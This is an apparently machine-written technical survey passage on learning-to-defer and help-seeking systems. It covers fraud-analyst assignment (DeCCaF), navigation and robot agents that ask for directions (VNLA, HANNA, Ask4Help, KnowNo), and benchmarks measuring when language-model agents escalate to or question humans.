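CoDoC does not choose between individual clinicians or limit how many cases each one receives. DeCCaF, the system in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, does both for a team of fraud analysts. It has three parts:

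- A classifier estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
- A second model takes the application and an analyst's identity and estimates the probability that this analyst would judge it correctly.
- A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within each analyst's limit.

Training weights each case by the cost of getting it wrong, so a missed fraud counts for more than a wrongly rejected customer. The second model learns from all the analysts' records together, which helps when each analyst has only a few.

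The third part matters because choosing who should decide each case in isolation can waste an analyst's time. Suppose an analyst has time for one of two cases. On the first, the analyst has a 95% chance of being right and the classifier 90%. On the second, the chances are 85% and 60%. Giving the analyst the first case, where the analyst is most reliable, yields 1.55 correct answers on average (0.95 + 0.60), while giving the analyst the second yields 1.75 (0.90 + 0.85). But the solver needs all the cases at once, so it suits applications that can wait for a daily batch better than instant payments.

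The test data were a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. A separate alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF distributed only those. The alert model, set for a false-positive rate of 5%, caught 52.1% of frauds in the months used to train and test DeCCaF. The other frauds were never passed on, so no rejector could catch them.

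The nine analysts were simulated, and their chance of error varied with the details of the application and the alert model's score. This is more realistic than simulating an expert who is perfect on some classes and guesses on others. The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1. One-vs-all is Verma and colleagues' method for several experts, adapted to unequal costs and workload limits.

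| False-positive rate of alerts | Cost of rejecting an honest customer | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

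DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every row, although its lead over random assignment in the first row was too small to distinguish from chance. One-vs-all did no better than random assignment in three of the six rows. The comparison does not include a plain confidence threshold, so it does not show how much of DeCCaF's advantage a much simpler rule could achieve.

The experiment also provides little evidence about when to defer. To test the model of the analysts, the researchers fixed the classifier's share at about a tenth of the alerts and sent the rest to people. The costs in the table leave out the analysts' time. In the second row, DeCCaF saves 1.18 per 100 alerts compared with the classifier alone, using about 90 reviews. If a missed fraud costs 100, as in the earlier bank example, each review saves about 1.3. The largest saving in any row is 4.3 per review, so if each review cost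 5, the classifier alone would be cheaper in every row. A system that chose how many cases to defer could do better by reviewing only the cases where review saves the most.

### Switching policies when the data shift

Fraud changes over time, and DeCCaF's estimates can be wrong for types of application that were rare or absent in training. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should change its deferral policy in such cases instead of using the same rejector everywhere. Pearson's 2024 thesis of the same title describes two methods.

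One method keeps the learned rejector but lowers the models' confidence when it estimates that similar cases were rare in training. The other switches policies depending on how familiar a case is. It uses conformal prediction, the technique Fang and Nalisnick used to build sets of options, to flag cases that are too unlike the training data. Flagged cases go straight to a person, and the rest go through the learned rejector. For instance, if the classifier reports 97% confidence on an application and the analyst model predicts 90% accuracy for the analyst, the learned rejector would leave the application to the classifier. But if the training data contain nothing similar, neither figure is very reliable, and the switching system sends the application to an analyst.

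Pearson and colleagues report that both methods outperformed existing ones in fraud detection and improved calibration. The thesis simulates the analysts and creates the shift by adding noise to the data. Sending novel cases to people makes sense only if people handle them better than the classifier, which can't be tested with simulated analysts. A wave of new fraud would also send many flagged cases at once to a team with fixed capacity.

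### The demand for human labels

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that standard learning to defer is impractical because it requires a human prediction for every training case. In their example, analysts review about 5% of an online merchant's purchases, so training on 100,000 purchases would require 95,000 extra reviews. If nine analysts all review every case so that the system can learn how they differ, they get through a ninth as many cases as they would with one review per case.

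A model of the analysts can fill in the missing answers reliably only if the reviewed cases resemble the unreviewed ones, and they usually don't. Suppose analysts see only purchases that are hard for the classifier, and they get 75% of them right. A model fitted to those reviews might also predict 75% accuracy on ordinary purchases, even though the analysts would get 98% of those right. A company that already defers hard cases therefore collects biased data for training its next rejector.

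All four of Leitão's team also co-wrote the DeCCaF paper, which is partly a reply to this objection. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's answer per case, and its classifier needs none. In the experiment, each analyst supplied 2,900 answers. But the researchers had distributed the training alerts among the analysts at random, so the test did not include the bias that Leitão and colleagues describe. A company could create such data by continuing to assign some cases at random, as the DeCCaF paper suggests. This would also measure each analyst's accuracy fairly, since a good analyst who receives the hardest cases will otherwise appear to be getting worse.

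Other methods reduce the number of answers needed from a single expert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* cites Charusaie and colleagues, who select which cases to ask the expert about, and Hemmer and colleagues, who infer the missing answers from a small labelled set. CoDoC needs little data because its rejector depends on a single score. It therefore cannot distinguish two patients with the same score, even if clinicians are much better at diagnosing one of them.

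When a purchase is declined, no one learns whether it was fraudulent, just as no one learns whether a rejected loan would have been repaid. Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer needs this information to evaluate the analysts. Simulation can provide it. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, records whether each payment is fraudulent, including blocked ones.

Mammography data can have a similar problem. In the second American dataset, a case counted as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Women whom the reader cleared were unlikely to have a biopsy in that time, so a cancer that the model detected and the reader missed could count as a false alarm by the model. This probably helps explain why readers' sensitivity was 96.7% there and only 67.6% under British double reading, where follow-up lasted 39 months.

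### What replayed answers leave out

In all these tests, people answered before any rejector chose which cases they would see. The British readers read an ordinary mix of mammograms, about 1.6% of which were from women with cancer. Under CoDoC, they would see far fewer mammograms, mostly ones with ambiguous scores, and they might know that the system had passed these cases to them. Reusing their old answers assumes that none of this would change their judgement.

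Small changes in readers' behaviour could substantially change the results. When tuned for specificity and paired with the first reader, CoDoC deferred about 3,900 of the 25,856 women and produced about 660 fewer false alarms than the diagnostic model alone. If readers became more cautious and recalled another 10% of the deferred women, that would add about 390 false alarms and cancel more than half of the gain. They might also catch more cancers, or read more carefully because they had fewer mammograms to read, so the replay could overestimate or underestimate CoDoC's benefit.

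Replay also fails in tasks such as driving, where each action affects the next case, because a log of human driving contains no decisions for situations the driver never reached.

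## Robots and navigation agents that learn to ask for help

Much of the research on robots that ask for help takes place in simulated buildings, because a program with the full map can act as the helper and compute the best move from wherever the agent wanders. A log of past driving has no such guidance for places that the recorded drivers never reached.

### Asking for directions

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) sets up a test called VNLA. In a photographic model of a real house, an agent must carry out an instruction such as "find a towel in the kitchen". It has one camera and no map, and succeeds if it stops within two metres of the right object. At any step it can ask an advisor, a program that computes the shortest route and replies with the next four actions in words, for example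 "turn 60 degrees left, go forward 2 steps".

The agent has a help budget. If a task allows T steps, each answer covers k actions, and the designer wants advice to cover a share τ of the steps, the number of requests is

B = τ·T / k.

With τ at 0.4 and k at 4, a 25-step task gets 2.5 requests, which the simulator randomly rounds to two or three. The agent's inputs include the number of requests it has left.

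The agent learns when to ask by imitating a teacher, another program that has the agent's true position during training. The teacher requests help in any of five situations:

- The agent is more than eight metres from the shortest route.
- Its probabilities for the next action are close to uniform, so it has no clear favourite.
- It has stayed in one place for nine steps.
- It has at least as many requests left as steps.
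- It has reached the goal but is about to walk on.

The table gives the share of tasks completed. The familiar buildings appeared in training, though with different tasks.

| When the VNLA agent asks | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| At the start, until the budget runs out | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| At random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| When the learned policy decides | 52.1% | 34.5% |

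Help made the agent about five times as successful in new buildings, and a third of that gain came from choosing when to ask instead of asking at random times. The agent still failed two-thirds of its tasks in those buildings, even with directions for up to 40% of its steps.

The teacher's knowledge of the map mattered very little. The first and last rules require the agent's true position, while the agent can check the other three itself. A teacher with only those three rules produced success rates of 51.9% and 35.5%, about the same as with all five. A teacher with only the two map-based rules produced 30.7% and 5.6%, hardly different from never asking. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that there was too little training data for the agent to learn the map-based rules, and that by the end of training it had memorised the training buildings, so it rarely got lost in them and saw few examples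 of when a lost agent should ask.

### Helpers with limited knowledge

VNLA's advisor is available everywhere and knows every route. *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) makes help scarcer in a simulator called HANNA. Its assistants stand at scattered points, and the agent can ask for help only within two metres of one. Each assistant knows a few routes and chooses the one that passes closest to the goal. It replies with directions that a person wrote for that route and a picture of the place where the agent should leave it. From there, the agent has to find the rest of the way or ask another assistant. The agent has a limited number of steps but no fixed limit on requests.

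HANNA's teacher also labels the training data differently, by reviewing the agent's path after the agent finishes. Nguyen and Daumé chose this method because whether an agent is lost depends on what it would do next, which a teacher cannot observe in the middle of a task. The teacher marks a step as "lost" if the agent never got closer to its target afterwards. It recommends asking at steps where the agent was lost, or was both uncertain and about to make a wrong move, unless the agent had already asked at that spot.

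| When the HANNA agent asks | Success, familiar buildings | Requests per task | Success, new buildings | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.2% | 0 | 8.1% | 0 |
| At random | 78.4% | 4.1 | 36.0% | 6.6 |
| After every five steps | 86.6% | 3.5 | 33.6% | 7.1 |
| When the learned policy decides | 86.7% | 2.7 | 45.4% | 4.4 |
| Learned policy, directions followed perfectly | 90.2% | 2.4 | 79.0% | 3.0 |

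In familiar buildings, the learned policy succeeded no more often than a rule of asking after every five steps, though it made fewer requests. In new buildings, it was clearly better on both measures. Part of that lead may come from a difference in training. For agents that used the simpler rules, Nguyen and Daumé halved the weight of a training term that discourages repeated mistakes, because it made training collapse.

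The last row shows that following the directions perfectly in new buildings would add 34 percentage points, about three times what the learned policy gained over the simpler rules. In VNLA, by contrast, the agent did as well with spoken directions as when the advisor moved it directly. VNLA's directions come from a handful of fixed phrases, while HANNA's come from people, who write things like "walk straight to the carpet in the living room". The deferral rules in earlier sections assume that an expert's correct answer leads to a correct decision. But an agent that has to interpret the answer can misunderstand it, so q, the expert's error rate, should include these misunderstandings.

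### Choosing what to ask

Both agents can only signal that they need help. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) let the agent request one of three things: a description of where it is, a fuller description of the goal, or an easier subtask that leads toward the goal. A robot sent to find a rice cooker, which it has never encountered, might learn that the cooker is in the kitchen beside the sink, and it may already be able to find a sink.

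The agent keeps its goals in a stack. If it asks for a subtask and gets "find the statue in the hallway", it puts that goal on top of the rice cooker goal. When it decides it has reached the statue, it removes that goal and returns to the one below. Every question and every move carries a penalty, and stopping in the wrong place carries one that depends on how far the agent is from finishing. The agent learns which question is worth asking in each situation through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to lower the total penalty.

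Earlier systems learned to copy the questions people ask, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that these may be the wrong questions for a robot. People recognise objects easily, so they rarely ask what is next to them, but a robot with poor vision might need to know. In *Good Time to Ask* (2022), a navigation agent can ask a narrower question, namely where the target is in its current view.

In new buildings, an agent that could choose which questions to ask succeeded up to seven times as often as the same agent alone. It also did better than an agent that had perfect descriptions of its surroundings and goal but could not ask for subtasks, so breaking up the task helped more than extra information about it. The assistant in these tests was again a program that was always present and had access to the agent's position, the goal and the best policy. A person who can only guess where the robot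 is would give worse subtasks.

### Adding a request policy to a finished agent

*Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) adds a small network to a navigation agent that someone else has trained, without changing the agent. At each step, the network takes the agent's internal state as input and decides whether the agent or an expert acts next. This is similar to fitting a rejector to a classifier that has already been trained.

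The agent was trained on 75% of the training scenes and the request policy on the other 25%. The request policy therefore learned from places where the agent got lost, which probably avoids the shortage of examples that weakened VNLA's teacher.

Reinforcement learning trains the request policy with three penalties: 10 for failing the task, 1 for the first request in a task, and 0.01 for each step the expert takes. If a task would need 20 expert steps, the penalties for help total 1.2, so asking is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 12 percentage points. After the first request, each further expert step adds only 0.01, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 0.1 percentage points.

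These penalties discourage the policy from involving a person at all in tasks the agent can finish alone. But the penalty of 1 applies once per task, while the switching cost in the theory of shared control applies at every handover. The policy could call someone back ten times in one task for little more than the penalty for a single call, and a real person would find that tiring.

The added policy raised the success rate on an object-finding task from 52% to 86%, with the expert taking 13% of the steps. On a harder task, putting a room back in order, it raised the success rate from 7% to 90.4%, with the expert taking 39% of the steps.

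Singh and colleagues also trained one policy on a range of penalties for failure, with the current penalty as an input. A user who doesn't mind questions during the day but hates them in the evening can change the penalty without retraining the policy. VNLA's budget limits the number of requests in advance, whereas a penalty lets the agent ask for more help on a difficult task than on an easy one.

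During training, the expert is an algorithm that computes the shortest path. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that no such expert exists in practice, so they also tested the policy with a deliberately error-prone version of the algorithm and with people. They report strong results with both.

### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

A robot can also need help because an instruction is ambiguous. If someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, a better map won't help. Only the person knows which bowl they meant, and microwaving the metal one could start a fire.

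Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps those above a cut-off. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

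Conformal prediction sets the cut-off, as in Fang and Nalisnick's uncertain rejector. The misfit score of each example situation is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. With N examples and an error target of ε, the cut-off is the misfit score in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

when the scores run from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up.

With 19 examples and a 10% error target, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.80, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, it keeps both and the robot asks for help. If they get 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl, and the robot picks that up.

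The 18th score works because the score of a new situation from the same source, ranked with the other 19, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of taking one of the first 18, in which case the set contains the right option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly off.

This 90% is an average over new situations and over the possible sets of 19 examples. A designer has only one such set, whose true rate may be lower. About 42% of sets this small would give a true rate below 90%, and about 8% would give a rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and set a stricter cut-off, so that the target holds for 99% of the sets they might have drawn. To be 99% sure of reaching 85%, they have to aim for about 89%.

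As with the uncertain rejector, the result is an average over different kinds of cases and no longer holds if their mix changes. A robot could meet an 85% target by succeeding on 95% of requests that name an object and 75% of requests that say where to put it, if the two kinds are equally common.

Tasks with several steps need a further change, because each action affects the situations that follow. If each step were calibrated at 90% and errors were independent, a three-step task would succeed about 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues score each whole task by its worst step. If the model assigns the right steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task's misfit score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The same cut-off then applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

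Ren and colleagues tried both versions on real robots. The first task was to sort three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75%. The second was to handle objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The comparison method adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a set level. They tuned this level to match KnowNo's planning success.

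| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting, comparison method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, comparison method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo reached its planning targets with fewer requests for help than the comparison method, but it still asked at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting task. Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen calibration with GPT-3.5, an older language model that was biased toward the last two options. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the rate of requests rose to 86%. A poor model can therefore meet the target by asking the person for help more often.

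The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, 11% of tasks failed even though the plan was right.

KnowNo also assumes that the person always picks the right option. This is more reasonable here than in medical diagnosis, since people usually know which bowl they meant, but someone in a hurry can misread a list. If people chose wrongly in 5% of the kitchen requests, the rate of correct plans would fall from 87% to about 84%, just below the target.

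The method does not account for how much a question burdens the person or how serious a particular mistake would be. The robot asks for help even when the two remaining options are harmless, such as two identical cups, unless the designer has labelled both as acceptable. The method also minimises the average number of options in the set rather than the number of interruptions, although a set of two and a set of five each interrupt the person once. Ren and colleagues suggest minimising interruptions directly in future work.

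### Takeover as training

In all these systems, help serves the current task, but in robot learning, a person who takes over can also provide training data. A robot that learns only by copying recorded demonstrations does badly once it makes a mistake, because the demonstrator never made that mistake and so never showed how to recover. Interactive imitation learning addresses this by letting the robot act, having a person correct it in the situations it reaches, and training it on the corrections.

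A takeover can then be worthwhile even if its immediate benefit is less than the value of the person's time. Suppose the person's time is valued at 5 and the takeover prevents an expected loss of 3. Under the threshold rule, the robot should carry on. But if the correction also makes two later takeovers unnecessary, it saves another 10.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the robot decides when to call for a takeover based on novelty and risk, taking account of a budget for human help. A robot arm threading a cable might be about to drop it even in a position the arm has practised hundreds of times, so there can be risk without novelty. The arm might also handle a cable of a new colour perfectly well, so calling someone for every new colour would use up the budget on situations where it needed no help. A robot that considered only risk would depend on a risk estimate that may be wrong in situations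 unlike its training data.

A robot receives corrections only when it gives up control, just as a deferral system receives labels only for the cases it defers. A robot that is confidently wrong therefore gets no data to correct the mistake.

### One person for many robots

A robot that needs help 13% of the time would leave its supervisor idle the rest of the time, so it makes sense for several robots to share one person. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extends interactive learning to fleets of robots that share supervision in this way, and remote operators of driverless cars work similarly.

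Simple arithmetic shows how quickly sharing one person among several robots stops working. Suppose each robot needs the person on 13% of its steps, as in Ask4Help's object-finding test, and each robot's need for help is independent of the others'.

| Robots per person | Share of time the person is busy | Share of requests that find the person busy with another robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0% |
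| 3 | 34% | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 23% |
| 10 | 75% | 42% |

With five robots, the person is idle half the time but still misses almost a quarter of the requests. The independence assumption is also optimistic. HANNA's agent made 2.7 requests per task in familiar buildings and 4.4 in new ones, so if a company moved its whole fleet to a new warehouse, all the robots would ask for help more often at the same time.

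When two robots ask for help at the same time, the person should go first to the one where waiting would do the most harm. A robot that can't find a shelf may only be delayed by a minute or so, while one with a tray slipping from its gripper may drop it. The chance of failing without help is not enough to rank the robots, because the one looking for the shelf might be certain to fail alone and still be able to wait safely.

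A delay can also make an answer less useful. VNLA's advisor replies in the same step, and its directions start from where the agent is standing. If the reply came five steps later and the agent had kept moving, "turn 60 degrees left" would send it the wrong way. HANNA's picture of the destination would be less affected by a delay, because the agent could still recognise the place. An agent walking through a house can usually stop and wait for an answer, but a robot carrying a hot pan needs somewhere to put it down first.

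### Unfamiliar settings and current robot models

A robot that learns to ask for help by practising with an expert needs that expert throughout training. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) instead train an agent without an expert, then have it decide when to hand over control in an environment that has changed. They provide YRC-Bench, a set of test environments with simulated experts, and propose a new way to validate policies for this setting.

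The agent has no record of how good the expert is, so it can't estimate when the expert would do better. It also trains only in environments it has learned to handle. An uncertainty threshold that makes it ask for help on 5% of steps in training might make it ask on half its steps in a new environment, or hardly ever if it is confidently wrong. The designer can't find out which by testing in the training environment.

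Recent work applies these ideas to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, as Ask4Help does, but with a language model that also processes images. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots look up similar demonstrations before they act. A trained predictor estimates the uncertainty of the resulting action, and the robot asks an expert for help when the uncertainty is high. In every combination of model and task set, robots succeeded more often with these requests than without them.

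Such an improvement is expected when a capable expert takes some of the steps, so the comparison with a simpler signal is more informative. The trained predictor outperformed a rule based on action entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible movements. In VNLA, nothing the teacher could add had improved on a similar rule combined with two others that needed no map. The results may differ because the newer models more often assign high probability to a wrong movement, in which case their probabilities alone would not show when to ask.

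*INSIGHT* (2025) adds a small network to π0-FAST, a robot model that produces each movement as a series of tokens. The network reads the probabilities of those tokens and predicts whether the robot needs help at each step. Training and testing the network requires labels showing which steps needed help. *INSIGHT* considers two ways to define them. A step needs help either if the robot is making no progress at that step or if the whole attempt eventually fails.

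The choice of definition affects when the robot asks for help. Suppose a robot works well for the first 80 steps of a 100-step attempt, then drops a cup and fails. The second definition marks all 100 steps as needing help, so the predictor may learn to ask too early. The first marks only the steps after the drop, when it may be too late for a person to rescue the task. The first definition also requires a judgement about progress at every step. HANNA's teacher could make that judgement automatically from the distance to the target, but a physical task like folding a shirt has no such simple measure.

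## Tests of language-model agents that can ask a human

A language-model agent usually has no separate rejector, so the model that does the work also decides when to stop and ask. Nobody sets its threshold for asking, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behavior.

### Acting or escalating on a single prediction

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predicting recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. In the first of two turns, the model made its prediction. In the second, it received that prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

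The prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this figure and measured how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results to estimate the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. Under the basic cost rule with an expert who is never wrong, the threshold is 1 − c/K, so each implicit threshold corresponds to a ratio between the cost of a review and the cost of an error.

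| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above one half even for predictions that are certain to be right. The prompts in this test didn't say how to weigh errors against escalations, so none of the other thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt would have a system that acts as if errors were one-fifth as serious. Larger models did not consistently escalate more or less readily. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated much less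 readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The researchers then left the reliability figure out of the prompt. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without the figure and when the prompt gives its accuracy as 85%, they infer that it estimates its own accuracy at about 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

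GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy, 80%, was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by 38 percentage points on one type of loan application and overestimated itself by 27 on one type of Wikipedia comment. The method is indirect and assumes that a model responds to its own estimate for a case in the same way as to a percentage in the prompt.

### Stating the costs, and fine-tuning

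In a further test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% accuracy the best threshold for acting. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy given in the prompt was below that threshold and acted when it was above. They also varied whether the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Neither | Costs stated | Longer reasoning | Both |
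|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B barely used the costs unless it reasoned about them. With reasoning but no costs, it predicted more accurately but escalated too rarely. GPT-5-mini benefited from either the costs or reasoning, perhaps because its reasoning cannot be switched off completely.

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeds 1. At 80% accuracy, a cost ratio of 4 gives 0.8, so the model should act, while a ratio of 8 gives 1.6, so it should escalate. The trained model made the right choice in nearly 100% of cases, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training.

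When the prompt no longer gave the accuracy, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually as a figure between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the model could judge its own reliability. The test used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50. A model that assumed 80% accuracy on every case would act at ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at the rest. This fixed guess does well at the extremes because acting is right at a ratio of 2 whenever the true accuracy is above 50%, and escalating is right at a ratio of 50 unless the true accuracy is above 98%. The true accuracy matters most near the middle, and at a ratio of 4 the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught the model to apply the cost rule, but it still had no sound estimate of p, the probability that its prediction is right.

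### Removing information from long tasks

An agent in a long task has to notice that something is missing and work out what to ask. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this by deleting parts of complete instructions. The deleted part might be the goal (what to produce), a constraint (how to define a "top" customer), an input (which dataset to use) or context (which team should get the report). Only the user has the missing fact, so a larger model would not help here, although it did in Shaikh's tests of escalation between models.

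The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm. Pu and colleagues ran agents on each shortened task several times to find out whether the deletion mattered. Of the 285 tasks they kept, agents failed every attempt at 121, got varying results on 94, and reliably filled the gap themselves on 70. A good agent should therefore complete about a quarter of the tasks without asking anything.

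Agents could ask a simulated user questions. This user was a language model that had the original instructions. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved in at least one of three attempts (pass@3).

| Agent and benchmark | Attempts with a question | Solved, full instructions | Solved, shortened, no questions | Solved, shortened, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 73% | 100% | 47% | 78% |
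| GPT-5.2, MCP-Atlas | 97% | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 73% | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MCP-Atlas | 50% | 93% | 44% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 11% | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SWE-Bench Pro | 0% | 87% | 73% | 72% |

Asking a human recovered more than half of the performance that agents lost to the deletions on MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, but only some agents asked on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts at the tool tasks and 11% of attempts at the programming tasks, so how often an agent asks in one kind of work is a poor predictor of how often it asks in another.

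Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause agents more trouble than deleting it. Agents often made a confident but wrong assumption about the vague phrase, while a deletion sometimes made the gap obvious.

They also tested whether agents ask fewer questions when the human is less available. One version of the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a supervisor sitting beside the agent and waiting for questions. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas tasks, the agent asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Asking questions raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive.

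The executive's 124 questions added the equivalent of about 50 completed tasks, or one task for every 2.5 questions. The supervisor's extra 142 questions added about 27 more, or one for every 5.3. If a failed task carries a penalty of 100 and partial progress reduces it proportionally, the extra questions are worth asking only if the penalty for each is less than about 19, compared with about 40 for the first 124. Returns diminish, as they do for rejections in Chow's analysis.

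The agent also chose its questions somewhat sensibly. It asked about once per attempt when the missing detail was essential and the supervisor was waiting, but only 0.22 times per attempt when it could infer the detail and the user was the executive. However, only a sentence in the prompt represented the burden of a question on the user. Pu and colleagues did not deduct points for questions, and they leave a full accounting of the user's time to future work.

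### Gaps that appear only during the work

In *LHAW*, the gap is in the instructions, so a careful reader might spot it before starting. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts most of the gaps where an agent can find them only by working on the task. Half of its 300 tasks are code repairs, and half are database questions that the agent must answer by writing a query in SQL. Human annotators gave each task three to five "blockers", which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. For example, a question might ask for the number of "quick" pit stops in a set of motor races when the database doesn't define "quick".

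An agent has to resolve every blocker to complete the task, and it cannot reasonably guess the answers or find them by searching. Reference models solved at most 5% of the tasks when they could not ask. To check that the blockers emerge during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

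They score an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of its questions that concern a real blocker. Recall is the share of blockers that it resolves by asking. Then

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low, so an agent cannot get a good score by asking about everything. If a task has five blockers and the agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 14.5%.

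| Model and domain | Solved, full information | Solved, with the option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
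| GPT-5.3-Codex, code | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, code | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, code | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, code | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The share of tasks solved is again pass@3. It falls so far because an agent that misses one blocker fails the task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, close to its measured 39%.

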